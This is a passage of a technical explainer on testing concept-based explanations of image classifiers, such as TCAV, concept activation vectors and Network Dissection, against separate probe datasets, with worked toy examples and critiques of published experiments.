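# Checking concept-based explanations of classifiers on separate probe data

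## What concept-based explanations claim and which data test them

A concept-based explanation attributes a classifier's output to properties that a person can name. For example, a photograph was classified as "zebra" because of the stripes, or a room as "bedroom" because of the bed. Most of these methods are for neural networks that classify images, where the usual alternative is a heat map of the pixels that influenced the result. Schnoor, Said and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV* (2026) that a heat map shows where in the picture the model detected something but not what it detected, which might be the pattern or the colour.

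Concept-based explanations require data with labeled concepts, and a classifier's own training data rarely have such labels. A zebra photograph in a training set, for example, is labeled "zebra" but not "stripes". Analysts therefore use a second dataset, the probe dataset, in which people have labeled the concepts. It is typically not the classifier's training data, according to Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, and researchers have mostly picked whichever dataset happened to have concept labels. The explanation is therefore based on different data from those used to measure the classifier's accuracy. High accuracy on the test images doesn't show that the explanation is true, and an explanation that fits the probe images very well may still misdescribe how the classifier behaves in use.

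### Activations, probes and concept activation vectors

The target classifier is the trained model being explained, and the analyst leaves it unchanged. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. The numbers that a chosen layer produces for an input are that input's activations. There may be thousands of them, and they can be treated as coordinates, which makes each input a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The remaining layers turn that point into a score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

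A concept is a property that a person can name and label in an input. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that assigns each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Detecting the concept in a trained network then means finding a function of the activations that gives nearly the same number.

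That function is the probe. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "present" if the total is above zero. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary through the space of activations, ideally with the striped things on one side and everything else on the other. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it.

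Analysts fit the boundary with a standard linear classifier, either logistic regression or a support vector machine. They can also skip the fitting and subtract the average activations of the comparison examples from the average activations of the concept examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that subtraction gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing in tests on tabular data.

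All of this happens after the classifier is trained. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), by contrast, is a classifier that first predicts concepts and then uses those predictions to predict the class.

### The TCAV procedure

A CAV is a direction, and Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses it to compute a number for a given class. The method works as follows for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra".

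1. Collect pictures that show the concept and comparison pictures, usually random ones. Kim and colleagues sometimes made do with 30 concept pictures from an image search engine.
2. Run both sets through the classifier, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear probe that separates them. Keep the CAV, scaled to length 1, as *v*.
3. Take pictures of zebras. For each picture *x*, with activations *a*, compute how fast the zebra score *s* changes as the activations move along *v*. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇s(a) · v. The gradient ∇s lists how fast the score rises with each single activation; multiplying it entry by entry with *v* and adding up gives the rate along the arrow.
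4. Count. The TCAV score is the number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0, divided by the number of zebra pictures.
5. Refit the CAV against fresh batches of random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the resulting scores differ from 0.5.

A score near 1 is usually taken to mean that the concept mostly pushes the classifier towards the class, a score near 0 that it mostly pushes away, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of the derivative, so a concept that slightly raises every zebra score gets the same 1.0 as one that dominates those scores.

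The repeated runs are needed because any two sets of pictures yield a CAV. If the analyst uses random photographs in place of the concept pictures, the fitting still returns a CAV, but a meaningless one. A random direction has an expected score of 0.5, so Kim and colleagues used that value as the null hypothesis of a two-sided t-test, halving the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. The test let them discard "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier.

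Passing the test shows less than it seems to, though. With 500 runs, even a tiny effect becomes significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t statistic is 0.02 / (0.1/√500), or about 4.5, well beyond the usual cut-offs. More seriously, only the comparison pictures change between runs, so anything the concept pictures share besides the concept, such as grass behind every horse, affects all 500 CAVs.

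Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and image–text models. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often drops at first and then levels off. They attribute this to inputs whose derivative is so close to zero that the slightest change in the CAV flips its sign. An analyst could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They recommend averaging over many runs of modest size. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the examples for a single CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a derivative near zero contributes about one half. These recommendations conflict, but both address only random error, which is the lesser concern here.

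### A score of 1.0 for a concept the classifier ignores

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows an error that averaging cannot remove. Its chosen layer has two activations, z1 and z2, and its class score is 2·z1, so z2 does not affect the score. The concept, however, is present when z2 is high and absent when z2 is zero.

In the probe data, z1 and z2 occur together. The concept examples average 3 on z1 and 4 on z2, while the comparison examples average zero on both. Subtracting the comparison average from the concept average gives (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

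The gradient of 2·z1 is (2, 0), so the derivative along the CAV is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every input. All the derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 1.0. Fresh comparison examples will shift the CAV slightly around (0.6, 0.8), but every rerun will still give 1.0, as far above 0.5 as a score can be. The classifier does not use the concept, yet the usual reading of this score is that the concept supports the class for every input.

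The probe is quite good, even though the explanation is not. With the cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 2.5 along the arrow, an input with the concept but not its companion, at (0, 4), lands at 3.2. An input with only the companion, at (3, 0), lands at 1.8. The probe gets both right, but by a margin of only 0.7, compared with 2.5 for an input at either average. The explanation fails because z1 has a positive share in the arrow, here 0.6. TCAV counts signs, so it would give the same perfect score if that share were 0.01.

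Now suppose the probe had found the true direction, (0, 1). The derivative would be zero everywhere, and because the formula counts only values above zero, the TCAV score would be 0. A reader following the usual guide would take that for a strong negative influence, since, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, zero and negative derivatives give the same result. A fitted direction would never be exactly (0, 1). A tilt of 0.01 towards z1 gives a score of 1.0 and a tilt of 0.01 the other way gives 0, so reruns jump between the two. Repeated runs would at least expose that failure, and a smooth count would reduce it. Neither would help with the derivative of 1.2, which is far from zero.

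### Four claims that need separate evidence

The mistake in the toy case is to infer that the classifier relies on a concept because the probe works. Sentences like "the model recognises zebras by their stripes" encourage this mistake because they combine four claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that the classifier is accurate. The evidence for this is task accuracy, the share of held-out inputs it classifies correctly. Task accuracy does not measure how the classifier reaches its answer.

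Another claim is that the concept can be read from the activations. This is tested by probe accuracy, the share of held-out probe examples on which the probe gets the concept right. High accuracy shows only that the information is there. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained language networks on synthetic tasks in which one property was random noise, unrelated to the answer, and their probes could still read the property from the activations well above chance. When they made the networks smaller, task accuracy held steady while probe accuracy fell. This suggests that the larger networks had encoded the property in spare capacity. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke explain in *Probing the Probes* (2025), because the network may lack the concept or may encode it in a way that no linear probe can pick up.

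Another claim is that the probe captures the intended concept and not something that merely occurs with it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call this concept alignment. If the horses in the probe data stand on pasture, a probe that detects grass can pass for a horse probe, and testing it on more pictures of horses on pasture will not reveal the difference. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that a CAV's direction can also depend on where in the image the concept appears, and that CAVs for one concept can be inconsistent from layer to layer.

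For most readers, the important claim in an explanation is that the classifier uses the concept, meaning that its output would change if only the concept changed. TCAV approximates this test with a small change to the activations along the CAV, so errors in the CAV carry over to the result. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that when a CAV mixes the concept with others that tend to occur with it, it is impossible to tell which of them a TCAV score reflects. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a more direct test, which removes the property from the activations and measures the effect on the main task. This test still depends on alignment, because a drop in performance shows the importance of whatever the analyst removed, which may not be the named concept.

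In the toy case, the concept can be read from the classifier's activations, and the classifier can be arbitrarily accurate. The concept activation vector (CAV) is only partly aligned with the true direction (their cosine is 0.8), and the classifier does not use the concept at all.

### Which data answer which question

Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly split each of their probe datasets into 60% for learning the explanations, 20% for tuning settings and 20% for reporting results. Including the classifier's own data, the data have five roles.

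| Data | Labels | What the analyst does with it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier training set | Classes | Fits the target classifier | Does the classifier fit the examples it has already seen? |
| Task test set | Classes | Computes task accuracy | How often is the classifier right on new inputs? |
| Probe dataset, training part | Concepts | Fits the probe and so the CAV | Can a linear boundary separate these particular examples? |
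| Probe dataset, validation part | Concepts | Chooses settings, such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | Which of several candidate probes works best? |
| Probe dataset, test part | Concepts | Computes probe accuracy | Can one read the concept from the activations of new examples from the same source? |

None of these alone establishes alignment. The test and training parts of a probe dataset come from the same source, so features that accompany the concept in the training part also accompany it in the test part. Checking alignment requires additional examples in which the concept appears without its usual accompanying features, or those features appear without the concept.

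TCAV uses two sets of data to test whether a classifier uses a concept. The concept activation vector (CAV) comes from the probe dataset, but the analyst counts positive derivatives over members of the class, which Kim and colleagues took from labelled training data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead counted over the concept pictures themselves, so two published TCAV scores may describe different populations of images.

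The source of the comparison pictures also matters. If the striped pictures come from a catalogue of textures and the random pictures from ordinary photographs, a probe can separate the two sets by anything that distinguishes catalogue pictures from photographs. It will then be accurate on held-out examples from the same two sources, even if it does not detect stripes.

### Held apart, yet assessed together

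Data are held apart when no example is used both to fit something and to test it. This matters for probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted probes for 148 concepts, such as "building", "dog" and "car", on activations from a layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For each concept they used 50 pictures that showed it and 50 that did not. Every probe classified these pictures perfectly, but average accuracy on held-out pictures was 81%, where guessing would give 50%. A perfect fit is easy because the layer has far more activations than there are examples. Even in a hundred dimensions, a flat boundary can split a hundred points in general position however they are labelled, even at random. Kim and colleagues likewise measured the accuracy of their CAVs on a held-out set, a third the size of the training set.

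The rule covers the analyst's choices as well as weights. An analyst who tries ten layers and reports the one with the best result on the test part has used the test part for fitting. Choosing the layer after seeing the scores can determine the conclusion. With "dog" as the concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw TCAV scores of about 70% for the dog breeds at the layer they mainly studied, but no marked rise for dogs at several late layers of the same network.

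A model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations can be assessed together on the data it is meant for, while still keeping separate data for testing. One could label a sample of task inputs with both classes and concepts, fit the probe on some of them, and measure task accuracy, probe accuracy and the TCAV score on others that were not used to fit the model or the probe. The obstacle is the cost of concept labels. Random pictures are free, but concept labels are not, and Broden, a widely used concept collection, has on average about 50 examples per concept, according to Wenkmann and Garreau.

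Kim and colleagues' medical example shows why it helps to consider an explanation together with the classifier's errors. Their classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. That score alone could reflect a flaw in the explanation, but the classifier also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, as one would expect if the explanation were right. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give this kind of aneurysm less weight.

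In the toy classifier, changing the data changes the result. Suppose that among the inputs the classifier receives in use, z1 is 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, whether or not the concept is present. Concept examples from this population average (1.5, 4) and comparison examples average (1.5, 0). The difference is (0, 4), so the CAV is (0, 1) and the derivative falls from 1.2 to 0. The classifier and the concept are unchanged, so the earlier score of 1.0 came from the pairing of z1 and z2 in the probe data.

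Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations of one classifier changed with the probe dataset, so they advise choosing probe data whose distribution resembles that of the classifier's training data. This advice is sound, but it would not help if z1 and z2 were also correlated in the task distribution, the population of inputs on which the classifier is meant to work. The CAV would again point to (0.6, 0.8), and held-out task accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a classifier that relies on the companion does as well on such inputs as one that relies on the concept. Telling the two classifiers apart requires finding or making inputs in which the concept and its companion are not correlated.

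## One scene classifier explained with two probe datasets

The advice to match probe data to training data comes from an experiment in which Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier with two different probe datasets. The classifier is a ResNet18, a small standard image network, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, corn fields and hockey arenas. Since the network is the same in both runs, a claim about the network alone should not change with the probe dataset.

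Both probe datasets are parts of Broden, which combines four image collections and labels over 1,190 concepts, including objects, object parts, colours and textures. ADE20k has 19,733 images, mostly of whole scenes. Pascal has 10,103 images from a contest in recognising everyday objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20 and fitted every explanation twice, once on each dataset.

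The two datasets depict the same scenes differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. Pascal's tree farm images include people, unlike ADE20k's. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images (roughly 1,200 and 100 images). Chairs appear at fairly similar rates, 13.5% and 16.7%, although Ramaswamy and colleagues give them as their other example of a large difference.

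### Three ways of explaining the same network

The simplest method, which Ramaswamy and colleagues call the baseline, fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output for each image from the concepts that people labelled in it. It uses nothing from inside the network. An l1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights drives most of them to exactly zero, leaving a short list of weighted concepts. In one example, the explanation of "bedroom" has 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and sky (+1.3). A concept gets a positive weight by appearing in images that the classifier calls bedrooms, whether or not the classifier responds to that concept.

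Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) labels individual neurons with concepts. Each neuron in an image network produces a map of where in the picture it responds. The method keeps the areas where the response is unusually high and compares them with the regions that people outlined for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the area in both divided by the area in either. If a neuron responds strongly on 100 patches, beds cover 150 patches, and 20 patches are in both, the IoU is 20 / (100 + 150 − 20), or 0.087. The concept with the highest IoU over the whole dataset becomes the neuron's label, provided that its IoU is at least 0.04. This threshold is low, and many published labels are only just above it.

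For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted concept activation vectors on the layer just before the class scores, using logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights (l2). They compared the vectors from the two datasets but did not compute TCAV scores, which limits what this part of the experiment can show.

### Ice rinks, dogs and a neuron for tents

The baseline explanations changed a great deal. These are the concepts with the largest weights for four of the ten scenes that Ramaswamy and colleagues picked at random:

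| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

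Obvious concepts, such as the bed and the tree, appear in both explanations where both datasets contain enough of them, but most other concepts do not. Pascal probably has few hockey arenas and few labelled ice rinks, so the regression used whatever happened to be in the handful of images that the classifier called arenas. The roads in the hockey arena explanation are therefore poor evidence that the network recognises arenas by their roads. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not give the number of images behind each explanation, so how much of the difference comes from such flukes is unknown.

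Network Dissection labelled 123 neurons in both datasets. In their main text, Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 neurons whose two labels are very different. In the appendix they count 69, which matches the full list there. Both counts are around half of the 123. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. "Very different" is a matter of judgement, and the 69 include a neuron that went from "sea" to "boat" and two that went from "car" to "bus".

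Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the labels differed because a neuron responds to several unrelated things and each dataset reveals a different one. They took each neuron's label from one dataset and computed its IoU on the other. Only 7 of the 69 neurons reached 0.04 for both concepts on the same dataset, so they concluded that neurons responding to several things were not the cause.

This check is weaker than it looks because the datasets use different names for some objects. ADE20k has "plane", "autobus" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "airplane", "bus" and "train". In Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, 27 of the 69 neurons have a Pascal label of bus, airplane, train, TV monitor or potted plant, and all 27 of those labels score 0.0 on ADE20k. A label would score zero if ADE20k had no regions under that name, whatever the neuron responds to. Neuron 257, for example, is labelled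 "bus" on Pascal with an IoU of 0.279, the highest in the list, and "tent" on ADE20k with an IoU of 0.042. The different names don't explain this change of label, since "autobus" would have replaced "tent" if it had matched better, but the zero for "bus" is not evidence that the neuron ignores ADE20k's buses.

Some labels would change even if the probe dataset stayed the same. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new samples from one probe dataset, picking images at random with replacement, and reran Network Dissection on each. On average, a neuron's most common label appeared in 79.2% of the runs for ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, in 91.3% for ViT-B/16, which has a different design, and in only 27.8% for ConvNeXt-Base. If ResNet18 behaves like ResNet50,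 chance changes about one label in five, well short of half. The comparison is rough, because Yan and colleagues counted every change of label, even to a near-synonym. For a network like ConvNeXt-Base, a disagreement between two datasets would mean little without a bootstrap for comparison.

Yan and colleagues also derived a bound on how far a measured match can be from the true one. For IoU the bound is √(ln(2C/δ) / 2n), where C is the number of candidate concepts, δ is the accepted risk of error, and n is the number of examples in which the neuron responds or the concept is present. With 1,198 concepts, a 5% risk and 500 such examples, the bound is about 0.10, more than twice the 0.04 threshold for a label. The usual error will be smaller, because this is a worst case and Network Dissection compares regions rather than whole images, but the bound suggests that labels with scores of 0.04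 or 0.05 are not very reliable.

The bound assumes that the probe images are a random sample from the population of interest. Adding more Pascal images would bring the labels closer to those that an unlimited number of Pascal images would give, but not closer to the labels from ADE20k.

### What a cosine near zero shows

For the CAVs, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images of the two datasets combined. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it. The probes averaged 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

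However, the two CAVs for each concept pointed in very different directions. The cosine between two CAVs is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the mean cosine as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table. The 32 values in the supplement average 0.0875, which supports the table and corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a cosine of only 0.267. For "sofa", the cosine was −0.009, although the two probes had AUCs of 95.9% and 91.2%. Random directions in this layer's 512-dimensional space typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so the CAVs are only slightly more similar than chance would produce.

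Both sofa CAVs could be right, and the explanations built on them could agree, even though the CAVs differ. Suppose two activations are always equal in the data, both 1 when there is a sofa and both 0 when there is not. A probe that reads only the first activation has the CAV (1, 0), and a probe that reads only the second has (0, 1). The cosine between these CAVs is 0, but both probes have a perfect AUC and give identical answers on every image.

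Whether the explanations differ depends on the rest of the network. If the gradient of the class score is (1, −0.5), the derivative is 1 along the first CAV and −0.5 along the second. The TCAV scores are then 1.0 and 0, so an analyst would report that sofas support the class when using the first CAV and count against it when using the second. If the gradient is (1, 0.5), both scores are 1.0 and the explanations agree, although the cosine between the CAVs is still 0.

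In the case where they conflict, we can tell which is right. A sofa raises both activations by 1, which raises the class score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so sofas support the class. The CAV (0, 1) gives the wrong sign because it moves the second activation alone, a change that never occurs in the data.

The l2 penalty that Ramaswamy and colleagues used would prevent this exact failure. A weight of 1 on one activation gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the fit would split the weight equally and return the same CAV for both datasets. But real activations are correlated rather than equal, so what surrounds the concept can change the CAV's direction even if the penalty is negligible.

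Suppose a sofa raises both activations by 1 in both datasets. In one dataset, the other contents of the pictures add noise with a variance of 1 to the first activation and 9 to the second. In the other dataset, these variances are swapped. If the noise is normal and independent, the best linear probe weights each activation by its shift divided by its variance. The CAVs then point along (9, 1) and (1, 9), with a cosine of 18/82, or 0.22. With the gradient (1, −0.5), the derivatives have the signs of 8.5 and −3.5, so the TCAV scores are again 1.0 and 0, even though the sofa affects the network in the same way in both datasets. In this example, subtracting the average activations for pictures without a sofa from those for pictures with one, instead of fitting a boundary, would give (1, 1) for both datasets.

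A low cosine between two good probes therefore shows that the probe data and the fitting method helped to determine the direction. Running each probe on the other dataset's images would help test whether the two detect the same thing. In the noisy example, a probe's AUC falls from 0.77 on its own dataset to 0.60 on the other. Such a drop would not identify the cause, since a probe that had learned the usual background of sofas, the failure examined in the next section, could also do worse on new pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues report AUCs only on the dataset that each probe came from. They also don't report the cosine between CAVs from two halves of the same dataset, which would show how much of the gap is sampling error. For a concept that appears in 1% of pictures, the training part of Pascal has about 60 examples for fitting 512 weights.

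### How much of the classifier the probe images reveal

Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the two datasets another way in the supplement. They replaced the classifier's last layer with a new one trained on probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer took all 512 activations as input, so it did not depend on concept labels. It matched the original prediction on 63.7% of Pascal images and 75.7% of ADE20k images. They did the same for a bird classifier, using images from CUB, the dataset of bird photographs it was built for, and the new layer matched the original prediction on 89.3% of them.

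They describe these figures as strict upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation from each dataset can capture. That seems too strong, because the original last layer is itself a linear function of the same activations and would match every prediction. The shortfall measures how well one can recover that layer from a limited number of images. If they used their usual split, Pascal has about 17 training images per scene class and ADE20k about 32, which might account for part of the gap between the two. The figures are more useful for checking whether a probe dataset has enough images of the right kind, which an analyst can do before collecting any concept labels.

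### A repeat that compares importance scores

Ramaswamy and colleagues note that a shortage of probe datasets limited them to one classifier for each method. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal on another ResNet18 trained on Places365. The network is similar, but they compared the explanations themselves, which was not possible with the cosines. They used 730 concepts and 50 scenes, each with at least 20 examples in both datasets, which rules out some of the flukes that may have affected the hockey arena result.

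To put different methods on one scale, they ranked the concepts by importance for each scene and divided each rank by the number of concepts. They then averaged the absolute difference in these scaled ranks between the two datasets, over the concepts with non-zero importance. For TCAV the average was 0.41, or about 300 places in a list of 730. Two unrelated rankings would differ by 0.33 on average over all concepts, and by 0.5 for a concept at the very top of one of them. The two datasets therefore gave TCAV rankings about as far apart as unrelated rankings would be.

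Their reference method, a sparse regression from human concept labels to class scores much like the baseline, also moved by 0.41. This regression uses no CAVs, so bad probes cannot explain its instability. The set of images changed, and with it which concepts occur, how often, and which occur together.

Piratla and colleagues propose an estimator, U-ACE, that gives less weight to concepts with weak evidence. They use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to score how well each probe image fits the name of a concept. They then check how closely a linear function of the classifier's activations can reproduce those scores, and take a poor fit as a sign of a large error for that concept. Finally, they fit a linear regression from the concept scores to the class score, with a prior that pulls the weights of concepts with larger errors more strongly towards zero.

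In a simplified case, the estimated weight is u·w / (u·u + λσ²), where w is the direction that determines the output, u is the concept's average direction, σ² is the variance of that direction, and λ sets the strength of the prior. With u·w = 0.8, u·u = 1 and λ = 1, the weight is 0.73 when σ² = 0.1 and 0.08 when σ² = 9. Ordinary regression would give 0.8 on average in both cases, but its estimates would vary widely in the second.

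U-ACE cut the difference between the datasets to 0.19. Two other methods that use CLIP, but without the error estimates, came to 0.32 and 0.33, so the gain is not due to CLIP alone. However, a method can lower the difference by shrinking all its importance scores, and one that ranked the concepts alphabetically would score 0. Piratla and colleagues therefore checked how close each method came to the reference regression on its 20 most important concepts. U-ACE was off by 0.09 on ADE20k and 0.11 on Pascal, against 0.13 and 0.41 for TCAV. This is decent evidence that U-ACE does more than shrink the scores. It does not show that the explanations are true of the classifier, because the reference regression itself differs between the two datasets.

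### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bedroom, because of the bed" suggests that the network detects the bed and infers the bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that the bed should then be easier to learn than the bedroom. They took activations from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and fitted a linear model for each concept with more than 10 positive examples. They then compared each model's performance with the scene classifier's performance on its classes.

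The measure is normalised average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain the concept. Average precision ranks the images by the model's score and averages the precision at the rank of each true example, so it needs no cut-off. Precision depends heavily on how common the concept is. For example, a detector that flags 80% of the images with beds and 1% of the others has a precision of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.008), or 95%, if 20% of images contain a bed. If only one image in 365 contains a bed, its precision is 18%. Normalisation computes every precision as if the concept had the same fixed frequency, here 1/365 to match the 365 scene classes.

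On this measure, the median Broden concept scored 7.6% and the median Places365 class scored 37.5%. For CUB, with the frequency set at 1/200 for its 200 species, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The low frequency makes all these scores worse than they would be on ordinary data, but it applies equally to concepts and classes, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

Medians could mislead if explanations mainly used easy concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked ten random scenes with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits a class prediction into contributions from concept vectors and a remainder. For each scene, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and all five of their concepts scored lower, from toilet (39.9%) and shower (18.8%) down to screen door (9.6%). Some concepts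 were easier to learn than their scene. Water parks scored 38.3%, compared with 73.0% for roller coasters and 59.1% for hot tubs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, but a counterexample shows that it is not necessary. A network could detect five objects that are in every bathroom and in no other room, each correctly in only 70% of images, with independent errors. If it calls a room a bathroom when it detects at least three of them, it is right 84% of the time. The class is then easier to recognize than any of the concepts, even though the network uses only those concepts. A toilet, for example, may be hard to detect when it is partly hidden but still be useful whenever it is visible.

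The comparison also favours the scene classes over the concepts. Training adjusted the whole network to predict scenes, while each concept got only a linear model on features learned for another purpose, sometimes with barely more than ten positive examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with features from a Places365 network and found no significant difference. This addresses the concern that ImageNet features were unsuitable, but not the concerns about using linear models and having few examples.

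The result does undermine the inference that a model uses a concept if that concept has a large weight in the explanation. If a model cannot reliably find screen doors, the claim that it recognises bathrooms by them needs more evidence than a large coefficient. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the methods sometimes pick up correlations rather than causes, and suggest generating images with and without a concept to see whether the prediction changes.

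### How many concepts people can use

An explanation can also fail because readers cannot apply it, for instance when it draws on all 1,197 Broden concepts, as Network Dissection does. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three groups saw photographs with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they saw, which updated the explanation scores for four candidate scenes, and then guessed which scene the classifier had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

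| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | (no such task) | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is how often the candidate that scored highest based on the participant's ticks was the classifier's choice. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 4.8 points higher with 8 concepts than with example images, but this difference could easily be chance, given 25 people in each group and standard deviations of 24 and 30 points. The test also favored the concept explanations, because it used only photographs for which ticking the concepts perfectly would have led to the right answer.

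When participants chose between explanation sizes, given that explanations with more concepts were correct more often, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The recommended maximum of 32 is based on this result. It reflects what people prefer more than what they can handle, because no group tried to work with 64 concepts and participants' accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. The participants also had little experience of machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for a fault in a model might accept a longer explanation if it were more accurate.

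## Accurate probes trained without the concept

The two sofa probes in the previous section both did well on held-out images, but their CAVs were almost at right angles, so their accuracy did not show what either had learned. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this more directly by training probes on images that, according to the labels, did not contain the concept, and comparing them with normal probes on the same test images.

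As in the first section, the classifier is a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and the probes cover 148 kinds of object from Broden. Each object appears in at least 150 images and fills at least 1% of the picture. Each probe has 50 training images with the object and 50 without, and 100 test images of each kind. The activations come from a late layer. For images of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, this layer has 2,048 feature maps, each a 7 by 7 grid, which makes about 100,000 activations per image.

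### A horse probe that never saw a horse

For the concept "horse", the procedure works as follows.

1. Fit a normal probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on further images without horses, and keep those that it wrongly classifies as horses until there are 50. At an error rate of 19%, this takes about 260 images.
3. Fit a second probe, with the 50 false positives as its "horse" examples and the original 50 negatives as its "no horse" examples.
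4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, half of which contain horses.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call the direction of the second probe a false-positive CAV. The false-positive probes averaged 74%, only 7 points below the 81% of the normal probes. (Their pseudocode passes the whole pool of extra negatives to the second fit, not just the false positives. That must be a slip, because a probe that separates one random set of negatives from another would score about 50%.)

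A probe could reach 74% accuracy by detecting only grass, if 74% of the horse images and 26% of the others contained grass. Some of the false positives that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show suggest such cues. Those for "building" tend to include sky, and those for "car" include roads and buildings. The false positives for "dog", however, show features of other animals, which is a different kind of error. A probe that detects animals will accept most dogs, whatever is in the background. Exposing it would require images in which only the dog has been changed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of changing a dog in an image to a cat.

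The false-positive probe could also do well if the normal probe had found exactly the right direction. Suppose the normal probe's scores for images without the concept follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the concept adds 1.76. A cut-off halfway, at 0.88, gives 81% accuracy. The 19% of concept-free images above the cut-off have an average score of 1.43 and differ from other concept-free images only along this direction. With enough of them, a second probe would find the same direction. With a cut-off halfway between 0 and 1.43, it would classify 76% of the concept-free images and 85% of the concept images correctly, or 81% overall. This example involves no grass or other companion of the concept, and the false positives are just images to which the network responds somewhat as it does to the concept.

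Missing labels could have the same effect. As the last section described, two of Broden's image collections use different names for buses, trains and aeroplanes. A "negative" image may therefore contain the object under another name, and if a good probe detected it, that would count as a false positive.

The 74% is convincing evidence that held-out accuracy cannot show whether the training images contained the concept. It is much weaker evidence for the claim by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues that normal probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, which they define as features that predict the concept without being necessary for it. Testing that claim requires images in which the concept appears without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings appear without the concept.

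### Why so many directions fit the same examples

A linear probe on this layer has about 100,000 weights but only 100 training examples. Each example requires only that the weighted sum of its activations be positive or negative, depending on its label. If a set of weights meets all 100 conditions, adding any vector orthogonal to all 100 examples changes no training prediction. There are almost 100,000 independent vectors of this kind.

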